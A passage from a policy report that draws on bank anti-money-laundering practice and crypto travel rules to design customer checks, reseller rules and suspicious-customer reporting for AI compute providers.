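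Danske's management and its supervisors had received warnings much earlier. In 2007 the Russian central bank told them of possible tax evasion and money laundering worth billions of rubles a month. Denmark's financial supervisor, the FSA, asked Danske about it, and the bank's head of legal affairs and chief auditor replied that there was no problem. According to Eesti Pank, the Estonian central bank, Estonia's supervisor passed its own findings to the Danes in 2007, 2009, 2012, 2013 and 2014.

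In December 2013 an employee reported that the branch was knowingly dealing with criminals. When auditors from Copenhagen visited two months later, a colleague told them that the branch did not identify the real owners because doing so could cause trouble for clients if the Russian authorities asked. Danske still did not inform the authorities, and the affair did not attract wide public attention until 2017.

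In December 2022 Danske pleaded guilty to conspiring to commit bank fraud and agreed to forfeit $2.059 billion, with credit for about $850 million it was paying the Securities and Exchange Commission and Danish authorities. Because the fraud consisted of misleading the American banks, prosecutors did not have to trace any payment to a particular crime, as they would have in a laundering case.

### Intermediaries in computing

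An intermediary can stand between a compute provider and the real user in several ways, and the arrangement determines how much the provider can see.

| Arrangement | What the supplier can see | Closest equivalent in banking |
|---|---|---|
| A reseller signs up customers for a large cloud service, and each gets a separate account there | Each customer's usage, but perhaps no verified name | Payable-through account |
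| A managed-service firm runs its clients' computing through its own account | The firm's total usage | Ordinary correspondent account |
| A smaller provider leases a cluster from a larger one and divides it among customers, some of whom resell their share | Power use and, if the larger firm runs the network, traffic between machines | Nested access |
| A foreign company buys chips and rents them out from its own data center | The sale of the chips | None, because the seller keeps no account |

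Resale makes any threshold harder to apply, because a reseller with 100 small customers may cross it even if none of them would alone. But a supplier that runs the network has an advantage over a New York bank, because it may notice from the traffic between machines that the reseller's "100 small customers" are really one large training job.

The fourth arrangement has caused the most trouble. The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data to build AI models on Nvidia chips in data centers there. The Malaysian government said it was checking the account (Fortune, *Malaysia is verifying media reports*, 2025). Lawyers generally understood such rentals to be legal at the time. The law firm Morrison Foerster considers the November 2026 export rule's claims about the legality of earlier deals open to dispute.

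A larger case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that was once part of a Chinese gaming business and became Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia. Tom's Hardware reported in December 2025 that American and Singaporean officials had begun to ask whether Megaspeed was passing chips on to China, partly because it had imported more hardware than its declared data centers seemed to account for. Megaspeed also rented chips at sites in the region to the Chinese company Alibaba, according to a report carried by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. Nvidia said the service was permitted and that it had found no diversion, and Megaspeed said it followed export rules.

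Gooding reported in *Jensen Huang Faces Two New Bombshells as Nvidia Scrutiny Grows* that on December 8, 2026, US prosecutors announced charges against three people accused of diverting servers to China for Megaspeed and others. The charges have not yet been tested at trial. But the case shows that when a chip seller sells to an apparently eligible company in a third country, it learns little about who will use the chips, whether the buyer rents them out or ships them on.

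Chips leave a physical trail. C4ADS (2026), a research group in Washington, combined Southeast Asian trade data with Chinese government and corporate records to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users. A regulator could similarly compare a data center's imports with the number of chips it has installed, but there is no such check on a bank's statements about its clients.

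BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, explained that the November 2026 rule is meant to stop remote access from undoing the limits on exports. The rule's limit on computing for Chinese companies applies only if the exporter knows about those customers. In export law, however, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot protect itself by refusing to ask. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion, but it exempts qualifying buyers with American headquarters.

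### Three designs for a reseller rule

Suppose a foreign reseller rents 20,000 H100s from an American provider and has 400 customers, three of which use 3,000 chips each. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the reseller pays the provider $438 million a year. The law could deal with the reseller's customers in three ways.

In a look-through design, the provider investigates the reseller's customers itself. If each full investigation costs $100,000, checking all 400 customers would cost $40 million, or 9% of the reseller's bill. Checking only the three largest would cost $300,000, less than 0.1% of the bill. The reseller would probably object less to the cost than to giving its customer list to a supplier that could take those customers. It could send the list to the regulator or an independent checker instead. The design fails if the reseller omits a customer from the list, or if a listed customer is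 another reseller that conceals its own clients.

Under **certification**, the provider or an approved auditor examines the reseller's own checks, much as a New York bank examines a foreign bank's. One audit replaces 400 investigations, and the customer list can stay private. But audits can miss weak checks. Danske's internal auditors gave the Estonian branch's anti-money-laundering work the best of four ratings in November 2012, and gave its checks on non-resident customers the second best in August 2013. Certification would have less to build on in computing, because banks are licensed and supervised and compute resellers generally are not. An auditor should therefore pick customers at random, confirm that they exist, and compare their stated business with the computing they use.

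**The law can make the reseller liable** by giving it the same duties as any other compute provider and punishing it for neglecting them. The original provider then has little to do, and the government spends money mainly when something goes wrong. This works best against a firm with assets, in a country willing to prosecute. Singapore, for example, charged three men in 2025 with misleading server suppliers about the end users in deals worth about $390 million, according to Fortune (2025). A reseller with few assets can close and reopen under another name. Punishment is also slow. Danske pleaded guilty seven years after its branch gave up the business, whereas a developer can train a large model in 90 days and copy it elsewhere. A deposit that the reseller forfeits for a violation would help with resellers that have few assets, but only a power to cut off access quickly would help with the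 delay.

The Commerce Department's 2024 draft rule came closest to certification. It would have required foreign resellers to check their customers' identities and given American providers 30 days to drop any reseller that did not. Making providers liable for their resellers' failures as well would encourage them to vet resellers more carefully, but they might instead stop dealing with small resellers, as many banks have done with small foreign banks.

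The designs work better together. In the example, an auditor would certify the reseller, and an independent checker would investigate the three large customers. The reseller would have to disclose any customer that resells in turn, and a false statement to the provider would be a crime, as it was for Danske. The law could follow section 313 and bar resellers that have no real office or staff anywhere. It could also follow section 319 and give the reseller 10 business days to answer questions about a particular job before the provider shuts it off, which would usually be soon enough for a 90-day training run.

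No provider can shut off a foreign data center that owns its chips. But the exporter or the licensing agency can make the next shipment depend on records of who used the chips in the last one, which gives them some influence as long as the data center wants more chips.

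## Carrying the rules into a new industry: cryptocurrency exchanges

Compute resellers have no history of licensing or supervision for a regulator to build on. Cryptocurrency exchanges had almost none when the United States began applying bank rules to them in 2013, so they are the closest precedent for extending those rules to a technology business.

A cryptocurrency such as bitcoin exists as entries in a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers share. The ledger records every payment between addresses, but no names. Anyone can hold coins in a self-held wallet, which is little more than a secret key that authorizes payments from an address. Many people instead use an exchange, a company that swaps coins for ordinary money and usually holds the coins for its customers. A stablecoin is a coin whose issuer promises to keep its price steady, usually at one dollar.

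### From guidance to law

FinCEN began regulating cryptocurrency exchanges without a new law. In March 2013 it issued guidance that classed them as money transmitters, a kind of business it already regulated. Exchanges therefore had to register, run compliance programs and report suspicious activity, while people spending their own coins did not. In May 2019 FinCEN clarified that the travel rule, which requires banks to send identity details with a transfer, also applied to exchanges.

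The FATF brought exchanges into its standards in October 2018 and adopted the detailed requirements, including the travel rule, in June 2019 (FATF, 2026). The European Union passed its own version in 2023 and applied it from December 30, 2024. In July 2025 the US enacted a stablecoin law, the GENIUS Act, which gives issuers AML duties under the BSA and requires them to be able to freeze coins on a lawful order. The act takes effect no later than January 18, 2027.

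Guidance let FinCEN move quickly, but it left cryptocurrency out of the regulations. In October 2020, FinCEN and the Federal Reserve proposed adding what would have been the first mention of virtual currency in the BSA regulations, according to Morrison Foerster (2020). The proposal would also have lowered the threshold for recording international transfers and passing on the data from $3,000 to $250.

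The agencies withdrew the proposal in November 2026, citing the years that had passed and changes in crypto markets and law. EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026) reports that they had received nearly 3,000 comments, many of them form letters. Some commenters warned that a lower threshold would burden small firms and push people who send money home toward channels with less oversight. Both thresholds stay at $3,000, and exchanges must still consult FinCEN's guidance on how the travel rule applies to them.

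A compute regulator probably could not start with guidance, because cloud providers would not fit any category of business that American law already requires to check its customers.

### One transfer between two exchanges

Suppose that a customer of a French exchange sends €2,000 in bitcoin to a friend who uses an exchange in Singapore. The travel rule adds several steps to the payment:

1. The customer gives the French exchange the friend's name and wallet address.
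2. The French exchange works out which firm, if any, controls that address. A bank account number usually identifies the bank, but a wallet address does not identify the exchange. The French exchange can ask its customer, use tracing software or query other exchanges.
3. It sends the Singapore exchange both people's names and wallet addresses, along with details such as the sender's home address and identity document number. It uses a private channel, since anyone can read the blockchain.
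4. The Singapore exchange compares the friend's name with its own records and checks the sender against sanctions lists. If nothing is wrong, it makes the coins available.
5. Both exchanges keep the data.

A bank wire carries the sender's and recipient's names in the same message as the payment instruction, but cryptocurrency exchanges had to build a separate network to send them. An industry group published a common data format, IVMS101, in 2020, but competing systems emerged to carry the messages. Coinbase and 17 other American firms launched one of them, TRUST, in February 2022, almost nine years after FinCEN's first guidance. When South Korea's travel rule took effect the next month, its exchanges were split between two systems that could not yet communicate, which disrupted transfers between Korean exchanges for about a month.

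The amounts that set off the rule also differ:

| | Smallest transfer covered | Transfers involving a self-held wallet |
|---|---|---|
| FATF standard | Countries may limit the full data to transfers above $1,000 or €1,000 | The exchange gets the data from its own customer |
| United States | $3,000 | No special identity check |
| European Union | No minimum | Above €1,000, the exchange must check whether its customer controls the wallet |

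### When nobody answers at the other end

The travel rule took effect at different times in different countries: 2020 in Singapore, 2022 in South Korea, and 2023 in Japan and Britain. Exchanges in the early countries therefore still dealt with foreign exchanges that had no duty to send or accept the required data, which the industry calls the sunrise problem. They could block transfers to and from those exchanges and lose customers, or allow the transfers with incomplete information.

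As a compromise, Britain's financial regulator still requires British exchanges to collect, verify and keep the data when they send coins to a country without the rule. If coins arrive without the data, the exchange weighs the risk before releasing them. Investigators then have a record on one side of the transfer, but they may not learn who is on the other.

A self-held wallet has no company behind it to receive a message or answer questions. Under the EU rule, a customer can prove control of a wallet by, for example, making a tiny test payment from it. But the owner can then send the coins to anyone, and no exchange has to record that transfer.

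In December 2020, FinCEN's *Requirements for Certain Transactions Involving Convertible Virtual Currency or Digital Assets* (2020) proposed that banks and money services businesses verify customers, keep records and file reports when they dealt with self-held wallets. The digital-rights group EFF objected that the rule would extend the surveillance of traditional banking to cryptocurrency. FinCEN (2026) withdrew it on October 5, 2026, along with a proposal on mixers, which pool coins to hide their origin. It described the withdrawals as part of the Trump administration's deregulatory agenda.

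### Adoption on paper and in practice

In the FATF's 2026 survey, 91 of 109 jurisdictions (83%) had passed a law putting the travel rule into effect, up from 39% in 2023 and 73% in 2025. Part of the rise since 2025 came from a drop in the number of jurisdictions answering the question, from 117 to 109. The number with a law grew only from 85 to 91. Those 91 are 44% of the 205 jurisdictions in the FATF's global network, though some of the others ban cryptocurrency businesses outright and so have no exchanges to cover.

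The survey relies on governments' self-reports. FATF evaluations are less favorable, with 43 of 149 jurisdictions meeting or mostly meeting the requirement that includes the travel rule, though some evaluations date from 2020 and miss later laws. Enforcement is weak by the governments' own account, since 55 of the 91 had not yet issued a finding or taken any other supervisory action over the travel rule. Many of the laws are new, and the FATF suggests some supervisors may still be helping exchanges fix their shortcomings.

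The first exchanges to comply tended to be those that could lose licenses and depended on banks, like the American firms behind TRUST. Binance, the largest exchange, let customers withdraw up to two bitcoins a day without proving their identity until August 2021, when two bitcoins were worth nearly $100,000. It pleaded guilty to US charges in 2023. A compute rule would likely reach the big American cloud companies first too, leaving smaller and foreign providers to compete for customers who want to avoid scrutiny.

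According to the FATF, some offshore exchanges advise customers to hide their location with a virtual private network, and some open accounts at licensed exchanges while posing as ordinary retail customers. The second practice is the nested access that correspondent banks worry about. More than a third of jurisdictions with licensing or registration rules now apply them to certain exchanges based elsewhere. Governments have also had exchanges' apps removed from app stores and cut exchanges off from local banks. FinCEN severed the exchange MEXC from the US financial system on November 6, 2026, the day it announced the end of its $250 travel rule proposal, according to the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞's *美國FinCEN與聯準會撤回加密貨幣旅行規則提案* (2026).

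The FATF plans to review jurisdictions with large crypto sectors and publish results in June and October 2027. It has not named the jurisdictions or explained how it will choose them, as 蕃新聞's *FATF啟動虛擬資產重點審查* (2026) reports.

### Services with nobody in charge

Decentralized finance (DeFi) consists of blockchain programs that let people trade or lend coins without handing them to a company. The FATF divides these services into three groups: those with a known controller, those whose controller is hard to find, and a few that truly have no controller. Its standards cover the first two groups but not the third. The distinction has had little practical effect so far. Of 142 jurisdictions that answered, 132 had not identified any DeFi service on their territory that qualified for regulation, and only two had licensed or registered one.

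Governments can still discourage the use of such a program. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a mixer that ran as software its creators could no longer change or switch off. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024) found that its transaction volume and the variety of its users fell immediately and stayed lower. A federal appeals court ruled in November 2024 that the Treasury had exceeded its powers because nobody owned the software, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

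The issuer of a stablecoin can often freeze it in any wallet, including a self-held one. Even so, the FATF (2026) reports that most of the illicit activity that investigators have identified on blockchains now involves stablecoins. It describes a Cambodian financial group, Huione, that laundered at least $4 billion between 2021 and 2025. After a stablecoin issuer froze more than $29 million in a wallet linked to the group, Huione launched its own dollar-linked coin and marketed it as immune to freezing.

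### What blockchain data show

No study cleanly separates the effect of AML rules on illicit flows from the effects of other changes in the crypto market. *Sex, Drugs, and Bitcoin* (Foley, Karlsen and Putniņš, 2019) estimated that 46% of bitcoin transactions up to April 2017 involved illegal activity. *Blockchain Analysis of the Bitcoin Market* (Makarov and Schoar, 2021) put illegal transactions, scams and gambling together at less than 3% of volume. The difference does not measure the effect of regulation, because the two papers used different methods. Foley and colleagues started from known criminal users and inferred who else belonged to the same trading networks. Makarov and Schoar counted flows to services they could identify, which gives a much lower figure.

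Chainalysis, which sells tracing software to governments and exchanges, publishes yearly estimates of illicit cryptocurrency transactions. In recent years it has put their share of all transactions below 1%, but their estimated dollar value has risen, to at least $154 billion in 2025. Much of that increase came from parties under sanctions, so it is weak evidence about ordinary laundering.

These totals cover only addresses already linked to crime, and they grow as investigators find more. Chainalysis first estimated $24.2 billion for 2023 and raised the figure to $46.1 billion a year later. The data also tend to miss drug money that a dealer earns in cash and later converts into coins, because nothing on the blockchain marks it as criminal. Tracing companies disagree so much about payments between self-held wallets that the FATF could not publish definitive figures.

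The evidence that customers fled regulation is also mixed. Makarov and Schoar found that exchanges with weak identity checks served as gateways for laundering, which limited what strict exchanges could achieve. But in *The Impact of Cryptocurrency Regulation on Trading Markets* (2021), Feinstein and Werbach found that new rules and enforcement had almost no effect on trading volumes. Their study predates most travel rule laws, and most of the volume comes from lawful traders, who may care less about identity checks than launderers do.

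### Exchanges as places to trace and freeze money

A more favorable reading is that the rules worked by helping investigators identify suspects. In 2016 a hacker stole about 120,000 bitcoins from the exchange Bitfinex. The blockchain showed where the coins went, but the addresses did not identify the thief. Some coins eventually reached accounts at exchanges that held customer records, and those records helped investigators connect the theft to a New York couple. With a warrant, agents searched an online storage account, found the keys to most of the stolen coins, and in February 2022 seized about 94,000 bitcoins, then worth $3.6 billion.

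On this view, criminals' ability to use self-held wallets matters less because most of them eventually want ordinary money and have to exchange their coins through a business that can identify them or freeze the coins. The argument is strong for thieves who wait years to spend what they took, but weaker for those who move fast. North Korean hackers stole $1.46 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, and by June only 3.8% had been recovered, according to a FATF statement reposted by Comsure.

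Tracing also reduces privacy, because anyone who connects a name to an address can read that address's whole payment history. Coin Center, a group that advocates for cryptocurrency users, warns that making stablecoin issuers collect and keep identity data could expose people's finances to total surveillance.

A compute provider's customer records could help investigators in a similar way, such as by identifying who rented the chips behind a cyberattack. But there is no public ledger of computing jobs, so investigators would also need the provider's logs to trace the attack to a customer. A developer also doesn't need to return to a regulated business to benefit from a finished model, whereas a thief does need to return to one to turn stolen coins into dollars.

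### Compute services that resemble wallets and decentralized exchanges

Several ways of obtaining compute resemble the parts of the crypto market that regulators have found hardest to cover.

| Cryptocurrency | Compute | Who could carry out the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange that holds customers' coins | Cloud provider | The provider |
| Offshore exchange | Data center in a country without the rule | The provider, if its government or its chip supplier insists |
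| Exchange posing as a retail customer | Reseller posing as an ordinary developer | The supplier, by watching for unusual use |
| Self-held wallet | Chips that the developer owns | Only the owner |
| Decentralized exchange | Online market that matches owners of spare chips with renters | The company behind the market, if there is one |

Some of these markets, such as Vast.ai, are run by a company that could collect names. Akash Network instead matches renters and owners through a blockchain, so a regulator would have to find out who controls it or turn to individual chip owners.

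Such markets matter more for running models than for training the largest ones. The FATF warns that criminals can run open-weight models on their own chips to avoid the safeguards of commercial AI services. Training across scattered machines has been small in scale. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on machines in several countries, using about 1 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. By a common estimate of six operations per parameter per token, this took about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than 0.1% of the Biden order's threshold.

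A travel rule for compute could help with training runs that a developer moves from one provider to the next. Each provider would pass on the customer's identity and the number of operations so far. In the earlier example of 10^26 operations split equally among four providers, the run would reach the 50% warning at the end of the second provider's share, pass 80% during the fourth's, and become reportable at the end.

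The first provider may not know where a developer will continue training a model. The developer can save the partly trained model on its own disks and upload it elsewhere weeks later, much as a crypto user can pass coins through a self-held wallet. The second provider would see a large upload but not its history. It would have to ask whether the customer is continuing earlier work and, if so, obtain the previous provider's usage record before starting the job. A customer could lie, so the law would need to punish false answers.

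Before the duty began, providers would also need a common format for these records and a way to confirm one another's identity. Exchanges were still building both when the first travel rule deadlines arrived. Seven years after the FATF adopted its detailed crypto standard, fewer than half of the jurisdictions in its network had reported passing a travel rule law. If a compute rule spread as slowly, any fixed threshold in it would be out of date long before most countries enforced the rule.

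## Reporting suspicious customers

A reporting threshold misses anyone who stays below it. A bank can still flag such people in a suspicious activity report (SAR), which depends on its staff's judgment. Compute providers could have a similar duty, but no US office has the job of reading their reports.

### From an alert to a filed report

Suppose a landscaping company in Ohio normally takes in about $25,000 a month from local customers. On March 2 it receives $84,000 from a foreign company it has never dealt with, and the same day it sends $80,000 to a cryptocurrency exchange. The bank's monitoring software compares these transfers with the account's history and with the activity of similar businesses, and raises an alert.

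An analyst first looks for an innocent explanation, since an inheritance or the sale of a building can produce the same pattern. She reads the customer's file, looks up the foreign company and has the branch ask what the money was for. The owner says he sold some machinery but can't produce an invoice. On March 20 the bank's SAR committee decides that the transaction is suspicious. The committee does not have to prove a crime, or even identify a specific one.

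The amount that makes a report compulsory depends on the suspicion. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual for federal bank examiners, lists these levels:

- any amount, if the suspected criminal works at the bank
- $5,000 for other crimes, if the bank can identify a suspect
- $25,000 for other crimes, if it can't
- $5,000 for possible money laundering, evasion of BSA rules, or a transaction with no apparent lawful purpose

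The landscaper falls under the last of these. *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* (Electronic Code of Federal Regulations) also applies when a bank merely "has reason to suspect" something, so a bank can break the rule by overlooking what it should have noticed.

The bank has 30 days to file, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect. This period starts when the bank concludes that the activity is suspicious, not when the software raises the alert. In this example the SAR is due on April 19, 48 days after the alert. If a laundering scheme is still going on, the bank must also phone law enforcement immediately.

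The most important part of a suspicious activity report (SAR) is the written account of what happened and why it looks wrong. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, told the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) in 2024 that a SAR took 21.41 hours on average, ten times FinCEN's own estimate (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Second in a Two-Part Series on the Utility of BSA Filings*).

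The bank may keep the account open, and police sometimes ask it to. If the suspicious activity continues, banks have usually filed again on a 90-day cycle. The landscaper's second SAR would cover the 90 days up to July 18 and be due on August 17.

### Secrecy and protection from lawsuits

The bank must not tell the landscaper about the SAR. Neither the bank nor its employees may disclose a SAR, or anything that would reveal that one exists, even if a private litigant subpoenas it. A suspect who learned of the report could hide evidence or threaten the person who filed it.

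Banks were unsure how much this let them tell customers when they blocked a payment or closed an account. FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (September 2026), issued with the bank regulators, explained that the facts behind a SAR are not secret. A bank may ask where money came from, or tell a customer that it is closing an account over suspected fraud, as long as it does not reveal the SAR itself, even if the customer could guess that one has been filed. The statement did not change the rules, but Morrison Foerster reads it as a sign that regulators want banks to tell customers more.

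Federal law also protects a bank from lawsuits by the people it reports, even when it reports voluntarily. A bank therefore runs little legal risk by filing a SAR, but it can be fined for failing to file one.

### Crying wolf

Firms filed 4.3 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in fiscal 2022 and 4.8 million in fiscal 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025*. The ten largest filers accounted for about 48% of the 2023 total, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2023*. Raising the dollar thresholds for reporting would remove a much smaller share of SARs than of currency transaction reports (CTRs). GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) cites a FinCEN analysis in which doubling the thresholds would have cut SARs by 21% in 2018.

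Some of these SARs are defensive filings, in which a bank reports a doubtful case to avoid blame, whether or not the report is useful. The economist Előd Takáts modeled the problem in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006). In his model, the government can fine a bank for failing to report a transaction that later turns out to be laundering, but not for reporting a lawful one. For each transaction, the bank compares the cost of filing with the fine it can expect if it does not file:

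- expected fine = chance that the transaction is laundering × chance that the government finds out × size of the fine

Suppose that 1% of transactions are laundering, and that the bank's monitoring flags 90% of those and, wrongly, 10% of lawful transactions. Laundering then makes up 8.3% of flagged transactions and 0.11% of the rest. If the government uncovers one in 20 of the laundering transactions that the bank doesn't report, and a report costs $500 to file, the bank will behave as follows.

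| Fine | Expected fine, with a warning | Expected fine, without a warning | What the bank reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $208 | $3 | Nothing |
| $1 million | $4,167 | $56 | Transactions with a warning |
| $10 million | $41,667 | $561 | Everything |

With the $1 million fine, a reported transaction has an 8.3% chance of being laundering. With the $10 million fine, the chance is only 1%, the same as for a transaction picked at random. In Takáts's model, raising fines leads to more prosecutions at first, but very high fines bring the number back to its original level. Society is then worse off than with no fines, because the banks have paid for monitoring and paperwork that produced no extra prosecutions.

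Takáts proposed lower fines, perhaps with a period free of fines for banks that report well. He also suggested charging banks a fee for each report to discourage doubtful ones. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole. He concluded that fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful, because the government would then investigate more, which by itself raises the fine a bank can expect.

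In the model, a report conveys only that the bank is suspicious, not how suspicious it is. A real suspicious activity report (SAR) contains an explanation, so readers can put the worst cases first. Extra reports also hinder investigators much less when they search the database for a suspect's name than when they read reports to find new suspects.

The evidence for the model is mixed. Takáts noted that American prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined while fines and SARs kept rising, but prosecutions may have fallen for other reasons. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) studied Italian banks before and after inspections and found that inspections led banks to file more reports, not just more low-quality ones. This is compatible with the model, in which moderate pressure improves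 reporting and only excessive pressure worsens it.

Takáts also warned that technology could cause over-reporting by making reports cheaper to file. Thomson Reuters' *AI-driven SARs* predicts that AI agents will do this, producing a surge of suspicious activity reports (SARs) that may add more noise than useful intelligence.

### Attempts to reduce low-value reports

In October 2025, FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), issued jointly with the bank regulators, told banks that they need not:

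- file a SAR just because a customer's cash transactions are close to $10,000
- carry out a separate review after filing a SAR to see whether the activity has continued
- document a decision not to file

If a bank has to justify in writing each decision not to file, it has a reason to file defensively, because filing takes little extra work and is safer.

Banks may be slow to change. In its examination procedures, FFIEC has told examiners to check that a bank has procedures for documenting decisions not to file, though its manual now refers them to the new answers. A panel of bankers quoted in *From Guidance to Action* (2025), published by Verafin, which sells monitoring software, agreed to keep the repeat reviews. The 90-day cycle lets them put off new alerts about a customer they have already reported, instead of dealing with each alert as it comes in. The 4.8 million SARs filed in fiscal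 2025 do not reflect the new answers, which came out nine days after that year ended.

### What investigators do with the reports

The clearest figure on how often SARs start cases comes from the IRS. In fiscal 2025, 11.7% of its investigations began with a BSA filing, and the IRS traced 89.3% of those to a SAR, so SARs started about one investigation in ten. *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (Anthony, 2026) estimates from earlier years' data that the IRS opened about 2,631 investigations that year, which would mean about 275 began with a SAR. But the IRS is one of hundreds of agencies that use the reports.

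A much larger share of the new IRS investigations, 88.6%, had at least one BSA filing linked to the main suspect. This shows that the database usually contains something about the people the IRS investigates, but not that the filing made any difference. A restaurant owner, for example, may be in the database only because of large cash deposits.

SARs or CTRs were linked to 38.8% of the FBI's active investigations of complex financial crime in fiscal 2025, and to 15.1% of its terrorism investigations. These FBI figures have the same limitation, because FinCEN does not separate the reports that started a case from those that agents found later.

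Anthony, who works at the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that if reports mostly help once police have a suspect, police should get a warrant for the bank records instead. Warrants would protect privacy better, but police would first have to know which banks the suspect uses, which they can learn from a SAR.

In FinCEN's 2025 survey of users of its database, 90% of respondents said the data helped them find new leads. Only about 1,400 people answered, and FinCEN warns that the low response rate may limit the survey's usefulness. It does not give that year's rate, but in 2023 it sent the survey to about 14,100 users and received 1,518 replies, or 11%. People who rarely find anything in the database may be less likely to answer. GAO's 2020 survey is more reliable because it was representative of investigators, analysts and prosecutors at six federal agencies. More than 72% of them had used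 BSA reports between 2015 and 2018.

None of this shows how often a suspicious activity report (SAR) leads to a conviction. Congress required the Justice Department to provide annual statistics on how often SARs contribute to arrests and convictions. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that none of the agencies the department contacted had provided these statistics. The department said agencies had trouble connecting their use of SARs to case outcomes. The department's second annual report contained more statistics, and it has surveyed its agencies about what better record-keeping would require.

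Banks have tried to measure how useful their suspicious activity reports (SARs) are by counting how often law enforcement contacts them about one. In the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, 19 banks reported reviewing about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filing more than 640,000 SARs, or about one for every 25 alerts. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of SARs led to contact from law enforcement. The 4% excludes any SAR that an agent used without contacting the bank, and the institute's members would like less reporting.

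### False alarms among compute customers

Compute providers would also get many false alarms. Suppose that a provider has 10,000 customers, and that 10 of them are doing something the rule is meant to catch. Its screening flags 90% of those 10, but also 5% of everyone else:

- correct flags: 90% × 10 = 9
- false alarms: 5% × 9,990 ≈ 500
- share of flags that are correct: 9 ÷ 509 ≈ 1.8%

If the rule covers only the provider's 100 largest customers, and one of them is bad, the same screening gives:

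- correct flags: 90% × 1 = 0.9
- false alarms: 5% × 99 ≈ 5
- share of flags that are correct: 0.9 ÷ 5.85 ≈ 15%

At 21 hours each, 509 flags would keep five people busy for a year, while six flags would take one person about three weeks. Screening only the largest customers always means less work, but the flags are more often correct only because this example assumes that bad customers are ten times as common in that group. If they were just as rare there, 98% of the flags would still be false alarms.

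A second check that is as accurate as the first, and whose errors are independent of the first's, reduces the 509 flags to about 33, of which 8 are correct. The provider misses one more bad customer as a result. Asking the customer for an explanation can serve as the second check, though a well-prepared liar will pass it.

These accuracy figures are assumptions, and compute providers have few proven cases against which to test them.

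### A list of triggers

As in Egan and Heim's scheme, officials would have to tell providers what to look for. A useful list would contain things that a provider can see without opening the customer's files, and would make a report depend on how the customer explains them. For example:

| What the provider notices | Possible innocent explanation | When to report |
|---|---|---|
| Several customers share a director, address or source of payment, and together exceed the threshold | They are sister companies with separate budgets | They deny the connection |
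| Somebody else pays the customer's bill | The payer is an investor | The customer will not say who the payer is |
| A customer that said it would run a chatbot spends weeks training a model | Its plans changed | Its explanation does not fit its usage |
| A customer uploads terabytes of data and starts training at once | It is training data | The customer will not say whether it is continuing a run from another provider |
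| A reseller's "100 small customers" behave like one large job | The reseller has won a big client | The reseller will not identify the client |

Questioning customers before reporting them gives honest customers a chance to clear themselves and gives the reader of the report a specific claim to check. However, a match with a sanctions list should be reported without questioning the customer, because questions would warn them.

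The list should also name things that are not suspicious on their own, such as usage just below the threshold or a founder's nationality. Otherwise providers would report them defensively, as banks did with cash deposits near $10,000.

The bank deadlines are too long for compute. If a provider's software flags a 90-day training run on day 10 and the provider takes 30 days to review it, a report due 30 days later would be due on day 70. A compute rule could instead require the provider to finish both the review and the report within 10 days of the alert. If the activity continues, the provider could update its report every week instead of filing again months later.

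Takáts's argument against high fines applies to judgments about whether a customer is suspicious, but not to reports that a fixed threshold requires. Billing records show afterwards whether a customer crossed the threshold, so a provider gains nothing by reporting customers who did not. The serious penalties that Egan and Heim want could therefore apply to missed threshold reports, with milder ones for honest mistakes about who is suspicious.

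### Who would read the reports

Many government agencies use bank reports. In fiscal 2025, 464 agencies could use FinCEN's search tool, and government users searched BSA data more than 63.9 million times. Teams of investigators also meet regularly in 94 federal court districts to pick out promising reports and assign them to an agency.

Police seldom start with the name of an AI developer and look for its computing records, so a compute report that nobody read on arrival would probably stay unread. Too many weak reports would therefore do more harm in compute oversight than in banking.

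One candidate to receive reports of suspicious customers is the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, which proposed the 2024 draft rule. It could act if a customer had a hidden Chinese parent company, but export law gives it little power over an American developer training a model in the United States. FinCEN, another candidate, has a secure filing system and experience with confidential reports, but its expertise is in finance.

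Whichever office Congress chose would need engineers who can interpret usage logs and the authority to question both provider and customer. It would also need clear rules on what it may do next, such as refer a case to export investigators or order a pause while it checks the customer's answers. In the example, ten providers with 100 large customers each would produce about 60 flags, or about 11 after a second check. A small staff could read all of those, but not the 5,000 flags that would result if each provider screened 10,000 customers.

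### What a provider may tell its customer

Reports based on suspicion should be secret, at least at first, because a developer that learns of one could copy its partly trained model to another country within hours. Threshold reports need not be secret, since customers can work out from their own bills when they will cross the threshold.

The September 2026 statement for banks is a workable model for what a provider can say to a customer. The provider could ask what a job is for, who is paying and who else will use the chips. It could also tell the customer that it is slowing or suspending the job because the answers are incomplete, but not whether it has filed a report. A large developer might still take a pointed question as a warning. In the most serious cases, the provider should therefore call the office before it asks anything, much as a bank must telephone the police about a laundering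 scheme in progress.

Providers would also need protection from lawsuits, since a developer could claim large losses from a delayed model. Banks have very broad protection, and the wording that FFIEC quotes does not require them to have acted in good faith. Giving compute providers the same protection would be risky because they compete with their customers and could use a report to delay a rival. A compute law should protect only honest reports and let the customer see the report once the office closes the case, unless disclosure would endanger another investigation.

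## Sharing information between firms and government

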